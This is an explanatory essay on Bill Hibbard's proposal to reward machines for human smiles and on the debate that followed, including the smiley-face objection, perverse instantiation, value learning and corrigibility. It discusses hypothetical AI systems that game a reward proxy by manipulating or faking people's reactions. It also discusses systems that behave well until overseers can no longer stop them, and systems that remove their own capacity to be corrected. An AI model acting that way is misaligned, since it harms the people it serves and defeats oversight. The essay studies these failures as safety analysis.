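# Rewarding machines for human smiles, and the incentive to manipulate expressed reactions

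## The 2001 proposal to reward machines for human happiness

In 2001, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made an early proposal in the literature on AI safety to reward machines for human happiness. He suggested that engineers build machines that recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and learn to behave in whatever way produces more of it. Critics attacked the design, and Hibbard withdrew it in 2012, but the basic arrangement is still used. Social networks have ranked posts by the emotional reactions that users click, and companies train chatbots on their users' ratings.

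In each of these cases, a system learns from an expressed reaction, meaning anything a person shows or clicks in response to it, such as a smile, a laugh, an emoji or a thumbs-up. Its builders usually care about the underlying state that the reaction is supposed to show, which may be happiness, satisfaction or a life that is going well. The system can increase the reaction by improving that state or by manipulation, which here means influence that exploits or alters the person and does not serve them. Much of the debate since 2001 is about when manipulation would increase the system's reward.

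The proposal first appeared in Hibbard's *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), a three-page column in the magazine *Computer Graphics*. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted at a computer graphics conference the year before that people would develop intelligent machines in about 30 years, but Hibbard expected it to take about a hundred. He thought the machines would develop on Internet servers, talking with billions of people at once and getting to know each of them intimately. *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design*, his 2002 conference paper, added that this knowledge would give machines the power "to manipulate society in ways humans can never understand", which he called the real threat. So from early on, he proposed rewarding machines for human happiness as a protection against manipulation.

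### Reward and reinforcement learning

The design uses reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries different actions and learns to favor those followed by high rewards. A reward is a number the machine receives after it acts, high for good outcomes and low for bad ones. Hibbard, in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), described the method as a framework that separates a machine's motives from its means. The designer sets the motives by choosing the reward, and the machine learns how to obtain it.

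For example, a music player could use a camera to watch the listener, and receive +1 for a smile and −1 for a frown. With no instructions about which songs to play, it would start by choosing at random, and after some weeks it would mostly play songs that tend to be followed by smiles.

Hibbard (2008), in *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract*, lists four parts of such a learner: a reward, an algorithm for learning behavior, a model of the world, and a discount rate. The model matters because rewards often arrive long after the actions that caused them. A chess player who loses on move 40 may have made the mistake on move 12, and needs some understanding of cause and effect to find it. The discount rate sets how much future rewards count relative to present ones.

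In the standard form, the machine compares courses of action by the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is today's reward, r₁ is tomorrow's, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer sets. Suppose an action delights a person today, for a reward of 10, but leaves them slightly unhappy on each of the next thirty days, for a reward of −1 a day. With γ at 0.5, the later days hardly count and the total is about 9, so the machine learns to take the action. With γ at 0.99, the total is about −16, so it learns to avoid the action, even though the daily rewards are the same. The horizon, or how far ahead an action's effects count toward the total, can therefore matter as much as the reward itself.

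An optimizer is any process that searches for behavior with a high reward, and it is stronger the more options it can find and carry out. The music player is a weak optimizer because it can only choose a song. Hibbard's machine would be an extremely strong one because it could talk to everyone, simulate how people affect one another, and plan over years.

### The two steps of the design

In the first step, engineers build relatively simple machines that learn to tell happiness from unhappiness in facial expressions, voices and body language. Such a machine, called a recognizer, takes in a picture or a sound and outputs a score for happiness. The column does not explain how to train one. In his 2004 symposium paper, *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research*, Hibbard names supervised learning as a way to make a fixed recognizer. In supervised learning, people label many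 examples by hand as happy or not, and the program adjusts its internal settings until its scores match the labels. It can then score faces that nobody has labelled.

In the second step, the engineers build the finished recognizer into a far more intelligent machine and connect the recognizer's score to the machine's reward. The machine receives positive reinforcement when people are happy and negative reinforcement when they are unhappy. Hibbard used the word "hard-wire" for this, which fits because the machine's standard of happiness stays fixed while it keeps learning how to act. He compared the result to humans' inborn feelings about food, warmth and danger. He called such rewards emotions, and he called this one love because it would drive the machine to make people happy and prosperous.

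The link between a person's happiness and the machine's reward therefore depends on two steps. The person has to express the happiness, and the recognizer has to read the expression correctly. The resulting score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that designers reward in place of what they want. Designers need proxies when they can't measure the goal itself, and a proxy does no harm as long as it rises and falls with the goal.

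Hibbard defended this proxy in the 2002 paper by appealing to democracy, which trusts people to be the best judges of their own interests. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) considers using a complex formula for human well-being instead, but sets it aside on the ground that human freedom is best served when people express their own well-being in their happiness. This design is attractive because no engineer has to decide what a good life consists of. However, it makes the reward depend on what people express, which other people, advertisers and machines can all influence.

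### Learned values instead of laws

The best-known alternative in 2001 was the three laws of robotics, which the writer Isaac Asimov had formulated in his fiction in 1942. Under these laws, a robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm by doing nothing. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the first two laws.

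Hibbard objected that laws are always ambiguous, so applying them takes judgment. For example, a surgeon injures a patient in order to prevent harm, so the first law forbids both operating and refusing to operate. He argued in the 2002 paper that the laws would protect no one if machines judged their own cases, and that human judges would be overwhelmed by the complexity of the problems that much more intelligent machines face. He compared the laws to expert systems, programs that engineers had filled with fixed rules in the hope of producing intelligent behavior. The real world had proved too complex for any such set of rules, and he saw no reason why rules for conduct should be easier to write than rules for intelligence. In his view, judgment is itself an intelligent behavior, and minds learn intelligent behavior by reinforcement, so the safeguard has to be in the values that reinforce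 behavior.

In the column, Hibbard also worried that a machine might act like a super-intelligent lawyer, looking for loopholes in the laws that bind it. Such laws would obstruct whatever else the machine was built to pursue, and the 2008 paper cites Kurzweil's view that a greater intelligence will always get around the measures of a lesser one. Hibbard concluded that designers should choose motives that give a machine no wish to evade restrictions.

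This is a strong argument against laws, but it shows less about rewards than Hibbard concluded. The argument from motive works only if the machine's score and human happiness coincide. A hard-wired recognizer is also a fixed rule, though a program extracted it from examples and no legislator wrote it. A powerful optimizer searches for whatever scores high under that rule, and any situation that scores high without happiness is a loophole. The machine needs no rebellious motive to end up in one, because its only motive is a high score.

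### Safeguards in the column

Hibbard did not believe that a bare happiness score would be safe, and the 2001 column already restricts it in several ways.

Hibbard first warned against using a single number such as average human happiness. If happiness runs from −10 to 10 and three people score 8, 8 and −4, their average is 4. If the third person dies, the average rises to 8, so a machine that maximizes the average would gain from the death. Hibbard instead proposed a mother's love for her children as the model, because she values each child and puts her energy where the need is greatest. His 2001 column gives no formula for this, so it describes the behavior he wanted but does not yet define a reward that anyone could program.

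Hibbard also suggested that machines could learn to predict future human happiness, as investors' learning machines already did with the prices of securities, and that these predictions could serve as rewards. He wanted the machines to predict measures of the quality of life as well, and named health and wealth. A machine can make people smile by being charming, but charm alone does not bring lasting improvements in their health or make them wealthier. However, rewards based on predictions depend on the accuracy of the model, and a machine that overestimates how happy its plans will leave people is rewarded for the mistake.

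The column also rules out any values in the machine's own interest. The machines must have "no ego", since people would not understand their thoughts well enough to resolve a conflict between the machines' interests and their own. A year later Hibbard conceded that machines would still develop some self-interest, because a machine that serves people better when its simulations are more accurate will learn to improve its simulations. He regarded such derived interests as safe because they remain subordinate to human ones. By 2005 he was more cautious, and added the condition that a machine should increase its computing resources only when its model predicts that the gain in accuracy will bring a net increase in human happiness. Without that condition, Hibbard wrote, machines might take resources that people need. The condition reduces this risk, but it relies on the machine's own prediction.

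The last of these safeguards concerns the machine's desire for company. People who love someone usually want to be with them, and a machine with that desire could become a nuisance or worse. Hibbard mentioned the film star Greta Garbo, famous for wanting to be alone. He suggested rewarding the machine when people want to be with it, which would lead it to attract their company without forcing itself on them. Of all the safeguards, this one comes closest to inviting the danger he feared, because the machine would earn the same reward whether people wanted its company because it was a good friend, because it flattered them, or because it had left them with few other friends.

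Hibbard did not expect engineers to adopt all this voluntarily, so he wanted regulation like the safety rules for cars and household chemicals. In the 2002 paper, he also asked that the machines' first human teachers be sane and well-meaning.

### The revisions of 2004 and 2008

The 2004 symposium paper turns some of these intentions into properties of the reward. Reinforcement learning already has a setting, γ, for the balance between the short and the long term. Hibbard wanted powerful machines to weight long-term happiness heavily, which in the example above means moving γ from 0.5 toward 0.99. Otherwise, he warned, they would produce immediate pleasure even if it led to unhappiness later. He also expected a long horizon to improve what the machine studies, because it would have to use its model of the world to work out what makes people happy over many years, rather than what makes them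 laugh.

He also gave unhappiness much more weight than happiness. The paper gives no figure, but suppose that every score below zero counts five times. Lifting one person from −4 to −3 then earns the machine 5 points, while lifting another from 7 to 8 earns it 1, so the machine helps the person who is worse off. This weighting puts into numbers the idea that the 2001 column illustrated with a mother. In 2005 Hibbard connected the idea with the philosopher John Rawls, who held that people ignorant of their own place in society would want wealth distributed for the benefit of those worst off. Hibbard also noted that a person whom nothing could console might take up all of the machine's effort, leaving none for anyone else, but he hoped that a super-intelligence would be able to console any unhappiness.

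The heavier weight on unhappiness makes the danger from 2001 worse, since an unhappy person now lowers the average more and their death would raise it more. This explains probably the oddest provision in the design, which keeps the dead in the count at the maximally unhappy value. In the example of the three people, the death of the third now changes their score from −4 to −10, so the average falls from 4 to 2 instead of rising to 8, which gives the machine a reason to prevent the death. The fix was good enough that Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, a message to several mailing lists, could mention averaging as an acceptable way to combine the happiness of many people, provided that the machine gains nothing just from a change in their number.

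The largest change was to the recognizer. Hibbard expected machine intelligence to change the world and the people in it, so a recognizer that engineers trained once and then froze would fit only the people of that time. He therefore divided the machine into two sets of learning processes. One set learns to recognize humans and their happiness, and is reinforced by the agreement of the people it currently recognizes as human. The other learns how to act in the world, and is reinforced by human happiness, judged by the criteria the first set has learned. In the 2006 message he repudiated the hard-wired version outright. He reasoned that people might one day be happier in other physical forms, and that a machine that understood this might rebuild itself to keep recognizing them. He thought it would be simpler to design continued learning into the machine from the beginning.

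This protects against an outdated recognizer, but it does less to protect the recognizer from the machine's influence. Agreement is also an expressed reaction, and the people who give it are in constant contact with the machine. If the machine's behavior changes what they are willing to call happiness, the recognizer will change to match. Hibbard regarded the details of the reward as political questions for an informed public to settle. His greatest fear was that corporations and governments would build machines for profit and military power.

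The 2008 version is the shortest. It proposes a bargain in which a mind may be far more intelligent than an ordinary person only if it values the "long-term life satisfaction" of every other intelligent mind. *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, 2012), which withdraws the design, treats the 2001, 2004 and 2008 texts as statements of one idea.

### Reactions and states

Psychologists have measured how well facial expressions indicate what people feel. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* cites a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, covering happiness, anger, disgust, fear, sadness and surprise. The correlation between the expected facial expression and a measure of the emotion averaged 0.31, so one accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the other. The expected expression appeared in roughly a fifth of the emotional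 episodes.

Positive emotions also differ in how closely they are tied to smiling. In *More than just smiling*, Manokara, Teulings and colleagues (2026) asked 163 young Dutch speakers to recount, alone in front of a camera, events in which they had felt each of 22 positive emotions. The participants picked out the few seconds in which they thought they had shown each emotion most intensely, and software scored their facial movements. Smiling was a distinctive feature of eight of the emotions, including elation. Nine others had characteristic movements that did not significantly involve smiling, such as a raised chin for determination, and five, including admiration, had no specific facial movement. The analysis corrected for how often people smile in general, so people may still smile when they feel determined, but a smile is poor evidence of that feeling. The researchers also left out pleasant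 feelings that last longer than a typical emotion, such as calm. Long-term life satisfaction lasts far longer still, and a few seconds of video are a weak basis for judging it.

People also smile when they are sad, or out of politeness when they feel little, as *No smile like another* notes in its review of earlier research. In the experiments of *Human perception and biosignal-based identification of posed and spontaneous smiles*, laypeople distinguished posed smiles from spontaneous ones better than chance, but not with high accuracy. The person smiling and an outside coder mostly agreed on whether there was a smile, but agreed much less on whether it was spontaneous. If onlookers provide the labels for the first step of Hibbard's design, the recognizer will learn to detect smiles reliably but happiness only roughly.

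These studies cover only faces, and Hibbard wanted to include voices and body language as well. A machine that had observed someone for years could surely judge that person's feelings better than a stranger with a photograph could. Some gap between reactions and feelings would remain, however. When a recognizer only observes, its mistakes are more or less random and partly cancel out. But a machine that chooses its actions by the recognizer's score will come to favor any action that raises the score, including actions that raise it because the recognizer is mistaken.

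A hotel can illustrate the three ways a measured reaction can rise. Suppose the reception desk has a panel of buttons, from a green smiling face to a red frowning one, and the owners pay the staff a bonus when a high share of the presses are green.

The person's state may improve. The manager repairs the heating, and in the morning the guests press green because they slept well.

Somebody may instead influence the person to react differently without making them any better off. For example, a hotel's heating stays broken, but the receptionist walks each guest to the feedback panel and mentions that she will lose her bonus if they press the red face. The guests slept badly but press green out of sympathy or embarrassment.

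Someone may also fake the evidence that reaches the recognizer. For example, a hotel's night porter could press the green button for satisfaction forty times in the empty lobby while the guests are cold in their rooms.

The owners could stop the porter's trick with a better recognizer, such as a camera that checks whether a guest is pressing the button. The camera wouldn't stop the receptionist, because her guests press the button themselves and the panel records their reactions correctly.

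## The smiley-face objection and the replies to it

The best-known objection to Hibbard's design is that a powerful machine would do what the night porter does, on a far larger scale. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), raised it in 2003. In his 2006 version, which people still repeat, the machine fills the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces because its recognizer scores them as happy people.

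People often treat two separate arguments as one. The first is that the recognizer may score the wrong things as happiness. The second is that even a recognizer that identifies every smile correctly would reward a machine for forcing people to smile. A more accurate recognizer helps only with the first, so the second needs a different answer.

### The exchange of May 2003

The dispute began with politics, when Hibbard criticized the institute's guidelines for safe AI on a mailing list. He objected partly because they left programmers to define key terms, which he thought would let wealthy organizations define them to suit themselves. Yudkowsky replied that few people want to destroy the world on purpose, and that he was more afraid of someone getting the definitions wrong and building a machine that did not do what they expected. Later that month he challenged supporters of regulation to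 name one rule, specific enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe outcome.

Hibbard responded to the challenge on May 29. He proposed that any machine that learns and can perform more than a certain number of operations per second (he guessed 10¹⁵) must have human happiness as its only initial reward. A recognizer trained by experts in human behavior would measure that happiness.

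In a message that Hibbard quoted the next day, Yudkowsky answered that the machine could satisfy this rule without improving anyone's life, either by giving people "euphoride", an imaginary drug, or by manufacturing quintillions of tiny mannequins. He added that the design would appear to work as long as the machine could not replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose the fight if it tried.

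The drug and the mannequins belong to different arguments. A mannequin produces a reward only if the recognizer misclassifies it as a happy person. Drugged people really are smiling, so the machine gets its reward even if the recognizer classifies their expressions correctly.

Hibbard replied that a machine like this would not be intelligent. In his view, the essence of intelligence is a model of the world that predicts the long-term effects of actions. An intelligent machine would learn that happiness goes with a loving family, enough food, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and that unhappiness goes with loneliness, hunger and drug addiction. He compared the machine to a baby, as he had earlier that month. A baby first loves its mother for simple things such as warmth, milk and smiles, and as its mind grows, it connects these to a rich set of values about her. Hibbard said that he loved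 the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but that his model of the world had never led him to consider drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

A long horizon rules out some drugs, since a machine maximizing smiles over the long term would not hand out one that brings a day of euphoria and a month of misery. But it does not rule out a drug with no bad aftereffects, or mannequins, which never stop smiling. A better model of the world does not help either, because it would include both the fact that mannequins are not people and the fact that the recognizer gives points for them.

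The comparison with the baby is more interesting, because something like it does happen to people. Adults do not love their mothers as a source of milk, and would not trade them for a better source. Early rewards helped form that love, but it no longer depends on them. If a machine's values developed in this way, mannequins might not tempt it. However, the built-in reward would then no longer control what the machine does, and its builders would have to hope that the values that replaced it were good. Hibbard had also argued that a machine's derived interests are safe because they stay subordinate to human happiness, which is hard to reconcile with values that no longer depend on the original reward. If the machine values families and friendship only as a means to its reward, it will drop them when it finds an easier means.

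Hibbard also pointed out that Yudkowsky's objection applies to any values defined by what a machine can observe. He took this as a point against the objection, since the alternative was to leave the values undefined, which would let builders interpret them as they liked. He was right that the objection is very general, but that seems a better reason to worry about it than to dismiss it.

### The galaxy of smiley faces

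In June 2006, Yudkowsky asked several mailing lists for comments on two draft chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book edited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and published in 2008. One chapter used Hibbard's 2001 column as an example of technical failure, in which a machine's code runs as written but does not do what the programmer thinks it does. Yudkowsky described a US Army attempt to detect tanks with a neural network, a program of many simple connected units that learns by adjusting the strengths of the connections. He then asked whether a network trained on smiling faces would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same category and, if so, whether a superintelligence that took its values from that network would tile the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces".

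Hibbard had three complaints. First, he had never proposed to use networks like the Army's. Second, by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, engineers could also build a recognizer more accurate than any human, and tiny smiley faces would certainly not fool it. Third, he had replaced the hard-wired recognizer in 2004, so Yudkowsky was criticizing an old idea. In his online reply, Hibbard put the second complaint more sharply, saying that the scenario requires a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human face.

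In his first answer to Hibbard, Yudkowsky wrote that the machine is its code, so it cannot look the code over and reject it for doing the wrong thing. He argued that a tank detector the size of a galaxy would have made the same mistake as the Army's, and that the mistake looks foolish only to people who know what the programmers wanted. He also argued that nobody would correct the machine in time. At first it would be unable to make molecular smiley faces, so nobody would tell it that they do not count. Once it could make them, its programmers' frowns would count for little against the vast number of smiley faces.

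Hibbard asked whether Yudkowsky meant a failure of intelligence or of friendliness (the list's usual word for safe motives). He argued that machines that learn by reinforcement are no threat if they fail at intelligence, as the tank detector did. If they are intelligent but unfriendly, Yudkowsky should demonstrate it on a strong version of the design. That machine should recognize people and their emotions as accurately as any human, keep relearning how to do so as people change, and have a model of what makes each person happy in the long term. It should also have the earlier safeguards about averages and the dead. Hibbard argued that the failure of a weaker design would show only that Yudkowsky had needed a weak example.

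This was a fair demand. Yudkowsky replied that the list would not fix the underlying problem, which was how any such machine learns its categories.

### Learning a category from examples

Yudkowsky explained this problem in a second answer to Hibbard that June, and more fully two years later in the blog post *Magical Categories* (2008). He accepts that a superintelligence could tell a smiley face from a smiling person, since telling two pictures apart is trivial if even one pixel differs. But nothing in the pictures determines whether both belong in the category "smile".

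He illustrates this with the story of the tank detector, which he had come across in several versions but could not trace to a source. Researchers take 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They train a network on half of them, and it classifies the other half perfectly. The Pentagon then tests it on its own photographs, and it does no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognize the weather. Nobody can show that this happened, so the story is not evidence that networks fail in this way. It does illustrate how a network could learn a rule that fits all 200 photographs but is not the one the researchers wanted.

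Yudkowsky made up two small datasets for the smile example. The machine learns from the first while it is still simple. Every item in that dataset is labeled, with a plus for three human smiles and a minus for some frowns, two cats, a boat and a car. The machine meets the items in the second dataset after it has become superintelligent. They include another smile and more frowns and cats, but also galaxies, nanofactories (factories that build things molecule by molecule) and molecular smiley faces. At least two rules fit the labels in the first dataset.

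| Items | Label in training | If the rule is "smiling people" | If the rule is "anything shaped like a smile" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human smiles | plus | plus | plus |
| Frowns, cats, boat, car | minus | minus | minus |
| Galaxies, nanofactories | none | minus | minus |
| Molecular smiley faces | none | minus | plus |

Both rules get every training example right, so no amount of checking against the training examples can show which one the machine has learned.

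Yudkowsky also counted the possible rules. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels. Each can be black or white, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images, a number with almost 20,000 digits. He treats a concept as any rule that sorts all these images into yes and no, so the number of possible concepts is 2 to the power of the number of possible images.

The same count is easier to follow for an image with three pixels in a row. There are 2³ = 8 such images and 2⁸ = 256 ways of sorting them into yes and no. If a teacher labels six of the images, only four concepts still fit, one for each way of labelling the last two. For either of those two images, two of the concepts label it yes and two label it no. The labels alone therefore give the learner no information about an unlabelled image. The learner can generalize only because it favors some concepts from the start, which researchers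 call its inductive bias.

The count is correct, but it applies equally to a recognizer for cats, and such recognizers work well on new photographs because their inductive bias suits the task. So the count cannot show that a recognizer for happiness would go wrong. Whether it would depends on the learner's bias, and in 2008 nobody knew how well the bias of future learners would match human categories in strange cases.

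Yudkowsky expected a poor match, because people draw the boundaries of such categories according to what they want. Someone sorting works of art would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, even though it is only paint. Hibbard readily excluded the molecular smiley face because he knew what his machine was for. New technology also creates cases that old examples cannot settle. A machine trained on photographs of living and dead people from ancient Greece would not learn whether switching off a patient's life support is murder. Nobody then was on life support, so the labels would not reflect what people now think about it.

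### What a better recognizer would fix

Hibbard answered that people agree about categories broadly enough to understand each other. He argued that a machine rewarded for agreeing with people about categories will learn the same ones. Some cases will be ambiguous, but almost everybody agrees that a tiny molecular smiley face is not a human.

Engineers who have heard of the objection can add smiley faces, dolls and mannequins to the training data and label them as negative examples, so the objection fails as a specific prediction about smiley faces.

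It does not defeat the general argument, at least for the 2001 design. In that design, the standard of happiness is set by a simple recognizer, separate from the part of the machine that has the intelligence. The machine may identify a smiley face correctly and still, without contradiction, get its reward from the recognizer. Similarly, a clever accountant can understand what the legislature meant by a badly written tax rule and still find the cheapest arrangement the rule allows.

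Rare mistakes also matter when the optimizer is powerful. Suppose the recognizer wrongly gives a high score to one in every million kinds of object. Testing it on random objects will almost never reveal a mistake, but a machine that searches through a billion designs will find about a thousand with wrongly high scores, and it will build the one that takes the fewest resources.

The 2004 design does better here because people can keep correcting the recognizer. But they have to notice a mistake before the machine can exploit it on a large scale, which is why Yudkowsky emphasized the cases a machine never encounters early in its development.

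### Forced smiles

At the end of the post, Yudkowsky drops the assumption that the recognizer makes mistakes. He supposes instead that it accepts exactly the human facial expressions that Hibbard would call smiles. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it appears to work. Once it is superintelligent and has its own nanotechnology, it can wire a human face into a permanent smile and copy it.

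Hibbard's charge of contradiction does not apply to this argument, because the faces are human and they are smiling. Neither the machine nor the recognizer has misclassified anything as a smile, so greater accuracy would change nothing.

A different target would help, however. Hibbard had asked for a recognizer of happiness that used voices and body language as well as faces, and hardly anyone would call a person with a wired face happy. In June 2006 Hibbard defended this wider target against Robin Lee Powell, another mailing list member, who objected that the machine could find people's pleasure centers and leave them switched on. Hibbard replied that most people would not recognize this as long-term life satisfaction, because they look for someone who is physically and socially active, loves somebody, does meaningful work and has curious conversations. He added that people express their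 emotions partly through what they say and the whole way they live. Powell thought no such patch would be enough. He said he would not switch on anyone's pleasure centers because he cared about what people say they want, whereas Hibbard's machine would aim only at what makes them happy.

Hibbard's answer does make cheating harder, because faking a life full of friends, work and conversation is much more difficult than fixing a smile in place. For a machine of moderate ability, the easiest way to produce all the signs of such a life may well be to help people live one. But the machine is still rewarded for the signs, and someone who is cheerful and busy because the machine keeps all bad news from them shows the same signs.

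The weak machine's good behavior also makes it hard to test. In 2003 Yudkowsky gave two explanations for this behavior, that the machine cannot yet replace people or that it expects to lose if it tries. Under either explanation, good behavior in the laboratory is little evidence of what the machine will do with more power. In the first case the machine has nothing to hide, but in the second it has a reason to keep pleasing its makers until they can no longer stop it. The long horizon that Hibbard recommended strengthens this reason, because smiles in ten years' time count for nearly as much as smiles today.

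Yudkowsky thought the 2004 revision, in which people's agreement shapes the definition of happiness, had the same flaw. He predicted the machine would mass-produce things that, by its own concepts, resemble programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, because hydrogen atoms are easy to make. In his 2006 message to Hibbard, he gave the example of tiny molecular speakers that chirp approval.

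This is a little unfair to the revision, because agreement rewards only the processes that learn what happiness is. As long as the processes that act stay separate, they have no direct incentive to build speakers. But they have an indirect one, because they get more reward if the definition of happiness is easy to satisfy, and they can make it easier by influencing the people whose agreement determines it.

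### Bostrom's and Soares's versions

Bostrom brought the argument about forced smiles to a wider audience in *Superintelligence* (2014). In his example, programmers give a machine the goal of making people smile, and it paralyzes their facial muscles into constant beaming smiles. If the programmers forbid it to interfere with the muscles directly, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they make happiness the goal instead, it implants electrodes in people's pleasure centers. Bostrom called such outcomes perverse instantiation. He stressed that even if the machine understands what the programmers meant, it will pursue the goal they wrote.

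In *The Value Learning Problem*, a 2015 technical report for MIRI, Nate Soares applied the idea to Hibbard's design. He expected the machine to build huge numbers of cheap animatronic figures that imitate happy people well enough to trigger the recognizer.

Soares explained this with a simplified space of possible outcomes whose three axes are the number of human-shaped objects that appear to show positive emotion, their average size, and their average moral worth. Almost all human experience comes from one small region of this space, where the objects are about two meters tall and are people. The recognizer learned from examples in that region, so nobody had to specify size or moral worth. But Hibbard's goal rewards only the number of objects. The largest numbers are possible only when the objects are very small, and the smallest objects that can imitate an emotion have little or no moral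 worth.

For example, suppose the machine has 7,000 kilograms of material and gets a point for every object that the recognizer accepts. That is enough material for a hundred people or seven billion one-milligram figures. The score includes no penalty for losing the people, so the machine builds the figures.

Soares compared this with linear programming, a branch of mathematics in which the best solution always lies at a corner or along an edge of the space of possibilities. He also quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who observed that a system whose goal depends on only some of the variables will often push the others to extreme values. The comparison is an intuition, not a proof, and it depends on a trade-off in which the machine gives up size and moral worth to make more faces. Where the easiest way to raise a score is to give people what they want, as when the hotel manager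 repairs the heating, the same pressure does good. Soares thought it promising to look for systems that do not push so hard, but he left this for other work.

Soares was much more skeptical about patching the goal. To stop the machine from building animatronics, the designers can require that the emotions come from actual humans, but it might then drug the humans. If the designers forbid drugs, it will manipulate the pleasure centers of the humans' brains directly. Each patch rules out one method, but the machine still maximizes the same number and switches to the nearest method that is still allowed. Soares thought it imprudent to build a machine that keeps searching for bad methods, even if the designers expected it to find no more.

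Designers also cannot forbid what they have not thought of. Soares cites a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. This is better evidence than the tank story because the experiment has a source, and it shows that even a simple optimizer can find a solution its designers did not foresee. Patches do sometimes work, though. A camera at the hotel's reception desk would stop the porter, because he can think of few alternatives.

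Soares also identified a problem with any machine that is meant to keep learning what to value, as Hibbard's 2004 design does. Suppose the machine currently rates animatronics highly, and its model of the world predicts that more training examples would lower this rating and lead it to build fewer animatronics. That outcome is worse by its current values, so it may remove the part of itself that learns from the examples if it can. AI researchers call a system corrigible if it does not resist this kind of correction, and Soares wrote that nobody yet had a complete proposal for such a system.

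In a footnote, he said Hibbard had since acknowledged the flaw in his suggestion. But the error Hibbard admitted in 2012 was a different one, in which the machine changes real people to make them easier to satisfy.

### Whether a machine that understands would comply

Richard Loosemore, an AI developer, also defended Hibbard's charge of contradiction. He argued, in 2013 or earlier, that a machine too confused to see the difference between maximizing human pleasure and putting everyone on a dopamine drip would also be confused about much else, including what happens if it sends a million amps through its own circuits. Such a machine, he concluded, would never become powerful enough to be dangerous.

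Loosemore later discussed the smiley faces in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* (2014). In the debate over that paper, he also objected to the kind of machine his opponents had in mind, saying that people who build real AI systems do not steer them with one quantity to maximize. In his own designs, many constraints shape a plan at the same time, so that as much as possible of what the system knows about the context affects the plan. In a machine like that, the knowledge that people would hate the dopamine drip would count against using it.

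Rob Bensinger, a writer who worked at MIRI, had answered the argument about confusion in 2013. He wrote that the machine need not be confused, because its understanding and its goals are separate parts of it. It may come to know its makers' wishes better than they do, but this would improve its predictions without changing its goal. Soares compares this to how people understand that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, but do not conclude that contraceptives are wrong.

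The obvious remedy is to make the machine's goal "do what we mean". Bensinger replied that somebody has to program this goal while the machine is still too simple to understand what the words mean. The builders need to know how to write the program before they have a superintelligence that could explain it to them.

Bensinger was right about Hibbard's 2001 machine, in which the reward comes from a fixed recognizer and greater intelligence only makes the machine better at obtaining it. Loosemore's best point concerned machines that use their understanding of people to choose plans. Such a machine might well avoid smiley faces, but only because someone had designed it to use its understanding that way. They disagreed more about what engineers would build than about logic, and neither could settle that at the time by examining a machine.

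### Faces and values in deep networks

Over the next ten years, deep networks (neural networks with many layers) learned to generate faces from examples, and then to discuss moral questions. Several writers took this as evidence against the older arguments.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) set out the usual argument that superhuman AI threatens human existence and listed what she saw as its weaknesses. One of her examples was the human face. Nobody could write down exactly which images look like a face, and small errors in a face are disturbing, but networks that learn from photographs generate faces that look right. If human values are like faces in this respect, machines may learn them closely enough for safety.

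Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, made a related objection in a 2023 critique of Yudkowsky. He argued that practical training can produce only a tiny fraction of conceivable minds. The same could be said of the concepts in Yudkowsky's count. Almost all of them sort images without any pattern, and no practical training method would arrive at them.

Soares replied to Grace on Twitter that he would be impressed when the image that a network rates as the most face-like of all looks human. A generator produces images like the many it was trained on. Hibbard's machine would search for whatever gets the highest possible score, which may be unlike anything in the training set. So Grace's faces show that networks can learn what is typical of a category, but not that their scores remain sensible when a powerful optimizer searches for the highest one.

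Some of what Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 has aged badly. In "Magical Categories" he mocked the idea of making a chess player by training a neural network on winning and losing sequences of moves. In 2016, DeepMind reported on a Go network that had learned from expert games and then from playing against itself. Without looking ahead, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong Go program. Networks can evidently learn a category such as "good move" much better than Yudkowsky expected. But happiness has no equivalent of the rules of Go, which determine exactly who has won and so allow training to correct the network in any position it reaches, however strange.

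In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that people at MIRI had thought it very hard to specify a function that rates outcomes as humans would, and that GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, goes a long way toward being one. He warned readers that he was not saying MIRI had expected machines to fail to understand human values.

Yudkowsky answered that it is much easier to get something into a machine's predictions than into its preferences, and that his old essays were about preferences. The essays only partly support him. The passage about forced smiles is about what the machine has a reason to do, but in the same post he also described the real problem as "one of communication", meaning that no training data can fully convey the boundaries of a category like "good". If a language model can learn most of those boundaries from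 text, that problem is smaller than he thought.

In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett accepted that GPT-4 might predict human morality without caring about it. He found this less plausible than the simpler explanation that good behavior generalizes to new situations, like many other things networks learn. He also argued that evaluating an action is usually easier than coming up with one, so people should be able to judge whether a machine slightly smarter than they are is acting badly, and adjust its rewards during training. He granted that success with GPT-4 does not guarantee success with machines smarter than humans.

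This evidence weakens the argument about mistaken categories most. It also suggests that a designer could deal with forced smiles by replacing the smile recognizer with a language model that reads a description of an outcome and rates it. Such a model would give low ratings to a galaxy of molecular smiley faces and to a city of people with wires in their cheeks.

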